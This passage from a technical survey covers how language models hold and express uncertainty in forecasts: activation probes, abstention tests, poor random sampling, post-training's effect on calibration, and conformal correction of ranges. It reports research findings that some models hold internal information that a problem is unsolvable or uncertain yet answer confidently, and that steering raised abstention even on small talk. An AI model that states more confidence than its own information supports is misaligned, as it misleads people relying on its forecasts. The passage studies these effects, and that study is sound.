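The missing butterfly effect weakens the case further. If small differences grow too slowly in a model, its forecasts from nearly perfect starting conditions will stay accurate for longer than the real atmosphere might allow. But the two-week limit also rests partly on simulations, and conventional models have to approximate the small motions that are supposed to cause it. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the success of AI models is a reason to revisit theories of predictability. In their tests on real weather data, a forecast model given ordinary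 starting conditions remained useful for 9.1 days, well short of two weeks.

If the limit holds, the forecast range for a day three or four weeks away should be close to the usual range for the season. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) tested two ways of setting the spread around a simple statistical forecast that far ahead. One based the spread on past weather at that time of year, and the other on the forecast method's own estimated errors. They scored about equally well on CRPS. Both gave the same spread regardless of the weather at the start. The researchers think some starting conditions are more predictable than others, so a spread that varied with them might score better.

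## What models hold internally and what they can say

A model might give too narrow a forecast range because it has no information about how unpredictable the quantity is, or because it has that information and doesn't use it. Claude Opus 4.6 did the latter when it wrote that Brazil's hyperinflation might end and then forecast that it would continue. Researchers can try to tell these cases apart by looking for the information in a model's activations and by asking the model about it.

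### How a probe works

As a language model reads a question, each of its layers represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers. To build a probe, researchers collect these lists for many questions and label each question, for example by whether the model went on to answer it correctly. They then fit a small model that predicts the label from the numbers, and test it on new questions. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes two probes that each use a single linear layer, essentially a weighted sum of the numbers. One uses the numbers after the last token. The other uses the numbers right after the question, before the model writes anything, to estimate the chance that it will answer correctly.

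If a probe succeeds, the activations contain the information in a form that a small model can extract, but the language model may not use it. The activations also contain much of the question itself, so a probe may just learn that questions about epidemics are hard. Researchers guard against this by keeping the probe simple and testing it on subjects it wasn't trained on. To find out whether the language model uses the information, they have to change the activations and see whether the model's answers change.

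### The spread of a model's own answers

Piskorz and colleagues built probes for numerical ranges. They generated about 66,000 series from waves, bumps and random noise, with different lengths, noise levels and scales. They gave each series to Llama-2-7B as text and recorded the activations of its last eight layers at the final token, which came to 32,768 numbers per series. The probe had to predict the quantiles of 100 continuations drawn from the model.

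Llama-2-7B writes each digit as a separate token, so a number that starts with 4 could still turn out to be 4, 47 or 4,700. A probe that can estimate the number's size beforehand is using information that the model has not yet written.

Ordinary probes work poorly when values range from near 1 to the thousands, because errors on the large values far outweigh errors on the small ones. Piskorz and colleagues therefore used a "magnitude-factorised" probe, in which one part predicts the power of ten and another predicts the number to multiply it by. For 4,700, the parts should give 1,000 and 4.7. They trained the probe to predict seven quantiles this way by minimising the pinball loss.

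From these quantiles they calculated the interquartile range (p25 to p75) and divided it by the median. This ratio closely matched the same ratio for the 100 continuations. The probe's 90% intervals contained about 91% of the continuations. The activations therefore encoded the spread of the model's answers before it produced any digits.

The probe worked less well on unfamiliar data. Piskorz and colleagues repeated the test on about 45,000 real series from 31 datasets, covering subjects such as births and air travel.

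| What the probe was trained on | Continuations inside its 90% intervals |
|---|---|
| Other series from the same real datasets | 88.5% |
| Series from other real datasets | 82.1% |
| Artificial series only | 67.7% |

They suspect the drop came mainly from the range of scales in the real data, where the model's answers ran from thousandths to trillions.

All of these percentages count the model's own answers, not real outcomes, so a probe could score perfectly on a model whose answers vary far too little. Piskorz and colleagues also compared the probe's single-number forecasts with the true next values and found them about as accurate as the average of the model's own answers, but this doesn't test the width of a range. The artificial series could be used to test width, since the researchers chose how much noise to add.

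The probe may also have calculated some of the uncertainty itself. The activations encode the series, and a series that jumps around leads to varied answers. Piskorz and colleagues used small neural networks as probes rather than weighted sums, so their probe might have measured the jumpiness directly. One could check this by training the same network on the raw numbers and seeing whether it did as well.

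### What a larger model would be sure of

Researchers need a target outside the model to study unpredictability itself. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) uses a larger model's confidence. It gives the example of two fragments about a Swedish lake. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one correct continuation, so a model that is unsure of the next word lacks knowledge. "Vänern is" has many good continuations, so even a perfect model would be unsure. The paper calls a small model's uncertainty about a word epistemic if the larger model is nearly certain, and "aleatoric-like" if the larger model is also unsure.

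In one test, researchers compared Meta's original LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters to versions with 30 and 65 billion, using Wikipedia articles created after the training data ended. They chose words on which the small model was about as unsure as someone choosing among four to eight equally likely options. The larger model was either almost certain of these words or about as unsure as the small one, and the researchers used a linear probe on the small model's activations to predict which. They balanced the examples so that the probe could not infer the answer from the preceding word.

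The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen word of one kind above a randomly chosen word of the other. Random guessing would give 0.5. All probes were trained only on Wikipedia.

| Small and large model | Wikipedia | Computer code | European Parliament | Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA 7B and 65B | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
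| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Sorting words by the small model's own uncertainty scored under 0.6 on Wikipedia, so the probes had found something beyond that uncertainty. Ahdritz and colleagues summarise their results as above 0.9 on Wikipedia and above 0.8 on new kinds of text, but only some of these model pairs reached those scores. The test also left out borderline words, and including them lowered accuracy for the LLaMA 7B and 65B pair from about 85% to 75%.

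They also tried a method that needs no probe. They showed the model the same text twice, with a possible next word filled in the first time, and checked whether it repeated that word. The idea is that the hint should sway the model if it lacks a fact, but not if several words could reasonably come next. A small model trained on artificial questions, some with fixed answers and some with random ones, behaved this way. The method reached an AUC of about 0.7 with LLaMA 7B but did little better than guessing with Pythia.

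A larger model is a poor guide to what is inherently unpredictable, because it also lacks some facts. If neither model can give an obscure footballer's birthplace, the method treats the birthplace as inherently uncertain, although a registry office could settle it. Hindsight causes the opposite error. A model trained on text from 2022 can confidently name the winner of the 2020 US presidential election, so the method treats the result as predictable, although nobody could be sure of it in 2019. Much of the uncertainty about the next word also concerns phrasing. A writer can continue "Vänern is" in many ways without any fact being in doubt. A probe could therefore do well on this test and still fail to distinguish an unpredictable outcome, such as the course of an epidemic, from a fact that can be looked up, such as a city's population.

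Later researchers have mostly studied other targets. The survey *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers largely judge uncertainty measures by how well they predict whether an answer is correct. For example, *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) predicted factual errors from how much a model's activations vary between layers. With Llama-3.2-3B, the method's AUC ranged from 0.89 on trivia to 0.51 on MMLU, a broad academic test.

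Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, tracked three measures of uncertainty token by token as small models reasoned through maths and logic problems. The measures predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUC of up to 0.81, and the first 300 tokens alone gave nearly the same accuracy. Two of the three are supposed to capture aleatoric uncertainty, but every problem had one right answer, so there was no real randomness to compare them with. Nahum and colleagues estimate aleatoric uncertainty from ambiguous wording. They deliberately exclude uncertainty that remains once the meaning is clear, which is the kind forecasters face.

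### Saying that a question has no answer

Researchers have also tested whether models can say that a question is unanswerable. For *Knowledge of Knowledge* (2023), crowd workers wrote questions with no known answer and explained why the answer was unknown. The researchers matched each question with a similar one that has an answer, so that models couldn't rely on the topic alone. *Don't Just Say "I don't know"!* (2024) had models sort questions into categories, including "futuristic" for questions about a future "we cannot know", such as which stock will perform best in 2030.

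*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models, including GPT-4o and o1, on 20 datasets. Another model judged whether each reply withheld a definite answer. The tested models handled questions with unknown answers fairly well, and were nearly perfect on one set of them. They did much worse when a question left out necessary information. A typical example gives a dog's prescription in milligrams per kilogram and asks how much to give her, but doesn't give her weight. Larger models were hardly better than small ones. Two models trained to reason abstained 24% less than the models they were built from, and often gave a definite answer after expressing doubt while reasoning.

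The good results on unknown answers are the most relevant to forecasting, but they may not extend to it. A model can learn that nobody knows the answer to a famous mystery because people have often written so. It has no such text to learn from when the question is how accurately anyone can forecast the number of Ebola cases in May 2027.

In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude that models are much better at recognising flawed questions than their own limits. They tested 18 models, each of which could answer a question, reply "Data Uncertain" if it was ambiguous or incomplete, or reply "Model Uncertain" if it was sound but too hard for the model. They scored each label from 0 to 100, combining how many cases the model caught with how often the label was right. On questions that require factual knowledge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 72 for "Data Uncertain" and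 29 for "Model Uncertain".

The scoring exaggerates this difference. A model that always replied "Data Uncertain" would catch every flawed question and, because the scoring weights both groups equally, would be right half the time. It would score 67 for flawed questions and 0 for recognising its own limits. In the knowledge test, 13 of the 18 models scored between 66 and 75 for flawed questions, so most did little better than a model that always gives that reply. On maths problems, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 68 and 0. But Claude Sonnet 4 scored 83 and 87 on the same problems, which no fixed reply could achieve.

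Neither label suits the Ebola question, which is clear but which no model could answer closely.

### Describing a die and rolling one

Someone who understands a fair die can say that each face comes up one time in six, and can roughly imitate it by calling out faces at random. *Do LLMs Play Dice?* (2024) was an early study that tested these two abilities separately in language models. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) found that Llama-3.1-70B could judge well whether a series of coin flips matched a given bias, but the flips it generated did not follow the bias it was given.

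In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) sent GPT-4o 200 separate requests of each kind.

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| A random whole number from 1 to 100 | 42 in 78% of replies |
| A random whole number from 1 to 10 | 7 in 97% of replies |
| A coin flip | Heads in 85% of replies |
| A with 70% probability, otherwise B | A every time |

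When they told the model not to pick 42, it picked 37 about half the time.

When they asked GPT-4o to describe the last of these distributions instead, it correctly gave 70% and 30%. That isn't very impressive, because the prompt had already stated the probabilities. Their test on US opinion surveys is more informative, because the model had to supply the distribution itself. When it stated how the public would answer, it put an average of 22% of the probability on the wrong answers. When it answered as 100 different people, one at a time, the average was 46%.

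*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 distributions. When a model wrote 1,000 numbers in one reply, the typical model passed a statistical test on only one distribution. When it wrote each number in a separate reply, ten of the 11 models passed on none. A test with 1,000 numbers can detect quite small errors, so a model that fails may not be far off, but some of the errors were large. Zhao and colleagues asked six models to describe people whose heights should have a standard deviation of 10 cm, and the actual standard deviations were between 0.9 and 5.6 cm.

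A tester who measures uncertainty by repeating a question may therefore find almost none, even if the model could have stated a sensible range. A probe like the one Piskorz and colleagues built would have the same problem, because it is trained to predict how much a model's sampled answers vary. If a model nearly always picks 42, the best such probe would predict a very narrow range.

### A label is not a range

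Labelling a question unpredictable is a different task from giving it a wide distribution. Montréal's population in 2027 and the Ebola count are both in the future, so a model could reasonably label both "futuristic", but a good range is far wider for Ebola than for Montréal. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out that AbstentionBench has only two classes of question, answerable and unanswerable. A model that answers "nobody knows" to everything about the future could do well on those questions without ever adjusting the width of its ranges. Another model might give excellent ranges and lose marks for answering.

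GPT-4o's stock forecasts, described earlier, suggest that a model can have one of the two abilities without the other. It judged the spread of monthly returns well but was overconfident about its weekly rankings. However, those were different tasks. A direct test would ask for a label and a range on the same questions, which none of these abstention tests did.

### Why knowledge might go unused

One possible explanation is that the model doesn't retrieve relevant information it holds. A list of rising prices looks more like a series to continue than a question about economic history, so the model may never use facts about how inflations end. In that case, a reminder should help. *SelfReflect* (2025) offers some support. It tested whether 20 models could describe their own range of possible answers, for instance by saying that they were 75% sure of Paris but that it could also be Toulouse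 or Marseille. They could do this accurately if researchers first sampled several of the model's answers and showed them to it. But naming the country did not improve the hyperinflation forecasts.

Models may also give narrow ranges because they follow the most likely story. Each token a model writes depends on the text before it. Once it has written that cases are rising, the most likely next sentence may be that they will keep rising, and the numbers then follow from that sentence. The sampling results fit this explanation. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes gave its top option more than a million times the probability of the next one. But a p90 is meant to be a high percentile, not the most likely outcome, so this explains narrow ranges only if the model first commits to one story and then generates quantiles to fit it.

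The model may instead have a habit of giving definite answers. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites research showing that models tuned to be helpful suppress refusals even when a question has no answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models had internal information about whether a problem was solvable but did not express it. Small changes can shift this habit. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024), models gave no answer to 1% of questions by default and to 10% when told to express uncertainty. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that one example is enough to change when a reasoning model abstains. A single example can't teach a model much about the world, so it probably changes how the model uses the information it already has.

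The clearest evidence for a habit comes from *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026), which found a direction in models' activations linked to abstaining and shifted the activations along it. Abstention rose from 0–44% to 88–98% on subjective, ambiguous and fast-changing questions, but it also rose from about 10% to 64–90% on small talk. A Llama model replied to a casual greeting by saying that there was no earlier conversation to go on. The direction seems to control how readily a model answers anything, not which questions it treats as answerable. If forecast ranges had a similar control, turning it up would widen the ranges for both Montréal and Ebola.

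### An experiment to separate the explanations

All three explanations could be partly true. Existing tests can't separate them well, because predictable and unpredictable questions also differ in subject, wording and typical answer. A better experiment would keep those the same and change only how much noise there is in the outcome.

A tester could generate series of 60 numbers that scatter around 500 with no trend. Every prompt would use the same words, and the series would have the same average and last value, differing only in standard deviation. If the noise is normally distributed, the right forecasts for the next value are roughly as follows.

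| Standard deviation | p10 | p50 | p90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 494 | 500 | 506 |
| 20 | 474 | 500 | 526 |
| 80 | 397 | 500 | 603 |

The tester would then train a probe to estimate the true standard deviation from the activations, ask the model how closely anyone could forecast the next value, and ask it for the p10, p50 and p90 of that value. This version can't test retrieval, because the numbers are in the prompt. To test retrieval, the tester could train the model on the same series under invented names, then ask about a series by name without showing its numbers.

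| Explanation | Probe | Statement | Stated quantiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the information | Does not follow the noise | Does not follow the noise | Do not follow the noise |
| The model doesn't retrieve it | Follows the noise only after a reminder | Follows the noise only after a reminder | Follow the noise only after a reminder |
| The most likely story takes over | Follows the noise | Follows the noise | Stay narrow unless the model first lists several outcomes |
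| The model has a habit of definite answers | Follows the noise | Stays confident unless the prompt invites doubt | Stay narrow unless the prompt invites doubt |

Real results would probably be less clear. The tester would also need to train the same probe on the raw numbers, to see how accurate it is without the model's activations. If pushing the activations towards "noisy" widened the stated quantiles, that would show the model uses the information.

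Parts of this experiment have already been done. The one-step test of Llama-2-13B on a chaotic series, described earlier, showed that a model's token probabilities can contain information about noise, but it did not include prompts for a statement or for quantiles.

*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on three simulated worlds, in which underlying facts help decide whether a journal accepts a paper, a company defaults or an AI system leaks a secret. Models read a short memo that reveals some of the facts, along with 25 example memos and their outcomes, and give a probability. Because the researchers wrote the rules, they can calculate the correct probability for every memo, such as 12.3% for one company's default. They can also raise the uncertainty by hiding more facts. Among 16 models, Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 came closest to the correct probabilities in two of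 the worlds and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra in the third.

But hiding facts changes the text of the memo, so a model could learn to be less sure when a memo reveals less. Yes-or-no outcomes have a deeper limitation, because a tester can't change their noise without changing their average. An event with a 30% chance, for example, always has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7. The experiment therefore needs numerical outcomes, like those in the game worlds that Lee, Merrill and colleagues replayed 1,000 times. It also needs access to activations, so outside researchers could run all of it only on models with downloadable weights. The companies that make the strongest models would have to probe those models themselves.

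## What training and later correction do to a model's ranges

A language model's ranges depend on what its training rewarded, and post-training rewards different things from the text prediction of pre-training. Anyone with a record of the model's past forecasts can also correct its ranges later without changing the model.

### What predicting text should teach

Pretraining should teach a base model something about predictability. The model's loss on each token is the log score of its prediction. This score is strictly proper, which means that the expected loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. Suppose half of the sentences that begin "The coin landed on" continue with "heads" and half with "tails". A model that gives each word 50% has an average loss of 0.69, while one that gives "heads" 90% and "tails" 10% averages 1.20. After "The capital of France is", spreading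 the probability would raise the loss. A model therefore does best by spreading its probability only where text varies.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extends this argument from single tokens to whole answers. Suppose a model gives its most likely answer 70% on many questions but is right on only 60% of them. Moving some probability to other answers would lower its loss, and training should produce such an easy improvement. But a model can make this change only if it can tell, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up with each answer. The researchers sampled many answers to each question and found that base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Models that reasoned in writing first were not reliably calibrated, and neither were post-trained models.

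These results may not carry over to forecasts, because the loss rewards a model for matching what people write, and people often write about the future with too much confidence. If a hundred articles about an epidemic predict between 20,000 and 25,000 cases, a model can predict the articles very well by putting nearly all its probability in that range, even if actual counts usually fall far outside such ranges. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites research suggesting that models may overstate their confidence because they imitate how people express it.

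Each event also happens only once. Thousands of articles give the final case count of the West African Ebola epidemic, and nearly all give the same figure. A model can learn the number from them, but not how much higher or lower it could have been. To learn that range, a model has to compare many epidemics, and people have written much less about most of them.

### Post-training and confidence

Evidence that post-training can harm calibration dates back to at least 2023. According to *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 from that year documented worse calibration after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests.

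Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the same pattern in six newer open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They measured expected calibration error on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. To calculate it, they grouped answers by the model's confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The table shows their results averaged over the six models.

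| Version of the model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68% | 0.06 |
| Instruction-tuned, same prompt as the base model | 72% | 0.19 |
| Instruction-tuned, in the usual chat format | 73% | 0.22 |

The error grew much more in some models than in others. In the chat format, it rose from about 0.06 to 0.11 for the larger Llama model and from about 0.06 to 0.42 for the smaller Gemma model.

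The instruction-tuned models were also more confident in an answer when the prompt presented it as their own than when it presented it as the user's, by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points depending on how the researchers asked for confidence. The answers were identical, so the difference can't reflect knowledge of the questions. It fits the idea that models tend to sound definite, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues reduced the overconfidence by presenting the model's answer as the user's.

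Such a habit could come from how models are scored. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite evidence that reward models, which grade answers during post-training, often give confident answers higher scores whether or not they are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can only help a model's score.

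Multiple-choice questions have right answers, so these results concern missing knowledge. The closest evidence on numerical forecasts is the Llama 3.1 comparison described earlier, in which post-training made forecasts of simulated epidemics much worse. But the assistants tested on QuantSightBench had all gone through post-training, and newer ones generally had better coverage than older ones, so post-training does not necessarily keep making ranges worse.

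### What a right-or-wrong reward favours

Much post-training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. For maths and factual questions, the usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose one answer has a 70% chance of being right and another has a 30% chance, and training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that gives the two answers in those proportions gets an average reward of 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58. A model that always gives the likelier answer averages 0.70. The reward therefore favours putting all the probability on one answer, as *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) also describes. The reward doesn't depend on any confidence the model states, so it doesn't correct a model that always gives its confidence as 100%.

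The same thing happens with numbers if the reward is the negative squared error of each answer. The expected squared error is then the variance of the outcome, plus the variance of the model's answers, plus the square of any constant bias. Any variation in the answers therefore lowers the expected reward, even when the outcome is very uncertain.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with a right-or-wrong reward. They used HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both of these from two thirds of the examples. They tested the model on new questions of this kind and on six other datasets. They also trained a version with a reward that included the Brier score.

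| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training with the right-or-wrong reward probably made the model nearly certain of every answer. A model that always claims 100% confidence has a calibration error equal to its share of wrong answers, and the errors in the table match that share exactly, at 37% on HotpotQA and 46% on the other datasets. The model's confidence also did no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. After this training, calibration improved on HotpotQA and worsened on the other datasets, but the improvement probably came only from the model getting more answers right.

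### How a proper score changes the optimum

Damani and colleagues' improved reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the model's stated confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states q, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, a model earns an average reward of 0.40 by claiming 100% confidence, 0.45 by claiming 50%, and 0.49 by claiming 70%. For any answer, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence equals p, the chance that the answer is right. That reward is p², so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove that both properties hold in general.

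Training on the Brier score alone would not work, because a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence in it. After a small Qwen model was trained this way in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), its accuracy was zero and its calibration error was 0.005.

Replacing the Brier score with the log score would bring back part of this problem. An answer with an even chance of being right would earn an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer could earn 0. Damani and colleagues' proof also requires an upper limit on the penalty, which the log score lacks.

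A similar reward exists for numerical ranges. Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, had a model answer each question 12 times and scored the answers as a distribution, using CRPS. They rewarded each answer according to how much worse the score would be without it.

Suppose the true value is 5 and three answers are 3, 4 and 8. Squared error penalises the 8 most. The CRPS of the three together, where lower is better, is 0.89. It would rise to 1.25 without either the 8 or the 4, and to 1.00 without the 3. The 8 therefore gets as much credit as the 4 and more than the 3, because it is the only answer above the true value. A small flaw is that the formula counts each answer's zero distance from itself. With twelve answers, this gives back only eleven twelfths of the correct allowance for spread, which favours distributions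 that are slightly too narrow.

Park and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on five datasets about the speed and memory use of programs and the properties of molecules. They then rescaled every method's spread in the same way. The coverage of 90% ranges was off by 3 percentage points on average with the CRPS reward, 15 with ordinary supervised training and 42 with squared error. The spread of the answers also followed their errors most closely with the CRPS reward. Rescaling probably could not fix the squared-error model's ranges because its answers had almost stopped varying.

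These results suggest that training with CRPS can teach language models to give ranges of useful width, as it does for weather models. However, more knowledge of chemistry or computing could remove much of the error on these datasets, so they are a poor test of whether a model knows when nobody could predict more accurately.

### Training on events that happen once

Unlike a correct answer to a maths problem, a good forecast can receive a bad reward. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance will still fail to happen about three times in ten. Proper scoring rules give the right probability the best reward on average, but some training methods distort those rewards.

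Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular training method, has the model answer a question several times. It subtracts the average reward for those answers from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) showed in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that dividing by the standard deviation makes models overconfident.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and the model answers 70% once and 90% once. Under the log score, the 90% answer scores 0.25 higher if the event happens and 1.10 lower if it doesn't, so on average it scores about 0.15 lower (0.3 × 1.10 − 0.7 × 0.25). But dividing by the standard deviation makes both differences the same size. The 90% answer then scores higher on average, because the event usually happens.

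In Bereket and Leskovec's simulation, GRPO drove nearly every forecast to 1% or 99%, the most extreme values allowed. Its calibration error was 0.24, compared with 0.002 when they left out the division. When they trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of gene experiments, the error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. Accuracy hardly changed in either test, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

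Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested how much a model can learn from single outcomes. Levy trained three versions of Qwen 2.5, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on school maths problems with answers between 25 and 75. The first version was rewarded for getting close to the true answer. For the second, Levy treated the answer as the percentage chance of a "yes" and rewarded the model for getting close to a randomly drawn result, 100 for "yes" or 0 for "no". The third was rewarded only for using the right format.

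| What the reward depended on | Share of correct answers after training |
|---|---|
| True answer | 0.75 |
| Random yes-or-no result | 0.65 |
| Format only | 0.675 |

Levy concluded that the random results usually did harm. The difference of 0.025 from the format-only version is one standard deviation between runs, so it could be chance. The larger gap from 0.75 is clearer evidence that the model learned little from outcomes. A single outcome gives very little information about a probability. Estimating a probability near 50% to within about 5 points takes about 100 outcomes, and the model trained on only 512 examples, each with a different problem. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets using standard GRPO, including the division that causes overconfidence, and says that this weakens the results for training on outcomes.

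Levy also trained models on the outcomes of real events, and they ended up answering 50% to every question. Training on prices from the prediction market Polymarket worked better, since a price of 70 cents gives the model more information than a single "yes". But the model also learns the market's mistakes. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, describe the choice between outcomes and prices as one between variance and bias.

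Larger models can learn from outcomes when trained with better methods. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 events from Polymarket, without GRPO's division. The model searched the news available on several dates before each event and gave a forecast each time. On 230 later events, its Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626. Giving every option the same probability would have scored 0.771.

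Training on several dates per event helped most with early forecasts. Compared with training on one date per event, it improved the score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead, but by only 0.017 for those made in the last three days. This suggests that the model learned more about handling questions far from resolution, though it does not show that the model learned which questions are inherently unpredictable.

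Most of the gain from training came from turning evidence into better probabilities rather than from finding better articles. When Ye and colleagues gave the trained and untrained models the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better. Giving either model the articles that the trained model had found, instead of those the untrained model had found, improved the score by only about 0.015.

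When Ye and colleagues restored GRPO's division step, scores got worse but accuracy stayed about the same. The model mostly lost calibration rather than resolution. Correction after training can fix this kind of error, which Forecaster C also made.

### Correcting probabilities with a second model

Platt scaling, the usual correction for yes-or-no forecasts, fits a single curve to past forecasts and outcomes. The curve might turn every 90% forecast into 80%, whatever the question is about.

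Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, trained a small language model to make corrections that depend on the question. It takes the question and another model's forecast, then gives a range of plausible probabilities. Training on outcomes alone can't show how wide that range should be, because a forecast of 60% give or take 7 points gets the same score as 60% give or take 20 points, whether or not the event happens. The researchers therefore also trained the model to match how widely human forecasts varied on Metaculus and how much prices had moved on Polymarket.

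On later questions from these two platforms, their method cut Claude Sonnet 4's calibration error from 0.104 to 0.027, and Platt scaling cut it to 0.034. Training on outcomes alone lowered the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.128, and adding human forecasts lowered it only slightly further, to 0.125.

The methods differed more on questions from Kalshi, which neither was trained on. Platt scaling raised Qwen3-32B's calibration error from 0.097 to 0.148, while the new method lowered it to 0.059. A correction that doesn't depend on the question can therefore worsen calibration when the mix of questions changes.

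The researchers also found that forecasts with wider ranges of plausible probabilities had larger errors. This is partly automatic, because their measure of width tends to be largest near 50%, where even a perfectly calibrated forecast has its worst expected Brier score. They left out sport, weather and cryptocurrency as too hard to model, although these subjects include many of the questions on which a forecaster most needs to recognise unpredictability.

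### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction is a simple way to correct numerical ranges, and it comes with a guarantee. Epstein and colleagues used it to repair the ranges on their Fermi questions. For 90% ranges, it works as follows:

1. Collect questions with known answers that played no part in training the model, and have the model give a range for each.
2. Measure how far each answer lies outside its range. If it lies inside, count the distance to the nearer end as negative.
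3. Sort the distances from lowest to highest. With n questions, pick the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 questions, this is the 90th.
4. Move both ends of every new range outwards by that distance, or inwards if it is negative.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means the new question could equally well have been any of the old ones. The new question's distance is then equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. If it is, the corrected range contains the answer. The guarantee holds no matter how bad the original ranges were.

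The 90% is an average over all the sets of past questions the tester might have drawn. With only nine past questions, the minimum for a 90% correction, the true coverage has about a one-in-ten chance of being below 77%. A 99% correction needs at least 99 past questions.

The guarantee also holds only on average across questions. Suppose a model gives ranges of ±1 on calm questions and ±10 on wild ones, with equal numbers of each kind of question. The outcomes are normally distributed around the model's medians, with standard deviations of 1 and 11.7. The correct distance to add is then 5.

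| Ranges | Calm | Coverage, calm | Wild | Coverage, wild | Overall coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | ±1 | 68% | ±10 | 61% | 64% |
| After adding 5 to each side | ±6 | nearly 100% | ±15 | 80% | 90% |
| After multiplying by 1.79 | ±1.79 | 93% | ±17.9 | 87% | 90% |
| After correcting each group separately | ±1.6 | 90% | ±19.2 | 90% | 90% |

Adding 5 to every range repairs the overall coverage but hides much of the model's information about which questions are unpredictable. Its ranges for wild questions were ten times as wide as those for calm ones, and after the correction they are only 2.5 times as wide. If the model had given every question the same range, the correction would have left all the ranges equal, so it can't add information about which questions are unpredictable.

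### Why no correction works for every question

A tester would like 90% coverage on every kind of question. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows why no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the outcomes. If questions can differ in arbitrarily small ways, a method that guarantees 90% coverage for each one must give ranges that are infinitely wide on average. No past question matches the new one exactly, so past outcomes don't rule out a far more extreme one.

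Barber and colleagues consider a weaker guarantee of 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of all questions, however someone chooses the group. They show that a method with this guarantee can do essentially no better than giving every question a wider, 99% range.

Testers can partly fix this by choosing a few groups in advance, such as epidemics and city populations, and correcting each one separately. The last row of the table shows the result. Each group needs enough past questions, and coverage can still vary within a group, for example because an epidemic in its first week is harder to forecast than one that is nearly over.

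The other common remedy is to widen ranges in proportion to estimated difficulty. The tester divides each past error by an estimate of how hard the question was, then finds the multiple of that estimate that would have covered 90% of the answers. The third row of the table shows the result when the model's own widths serve as the estimates. This method preserves the model's knowledge of which questions are hard, along with any mistakes it makes about difficulty. A model that wrongly gives an epidemic the same percentage width as a city's population will still do so after the correction.

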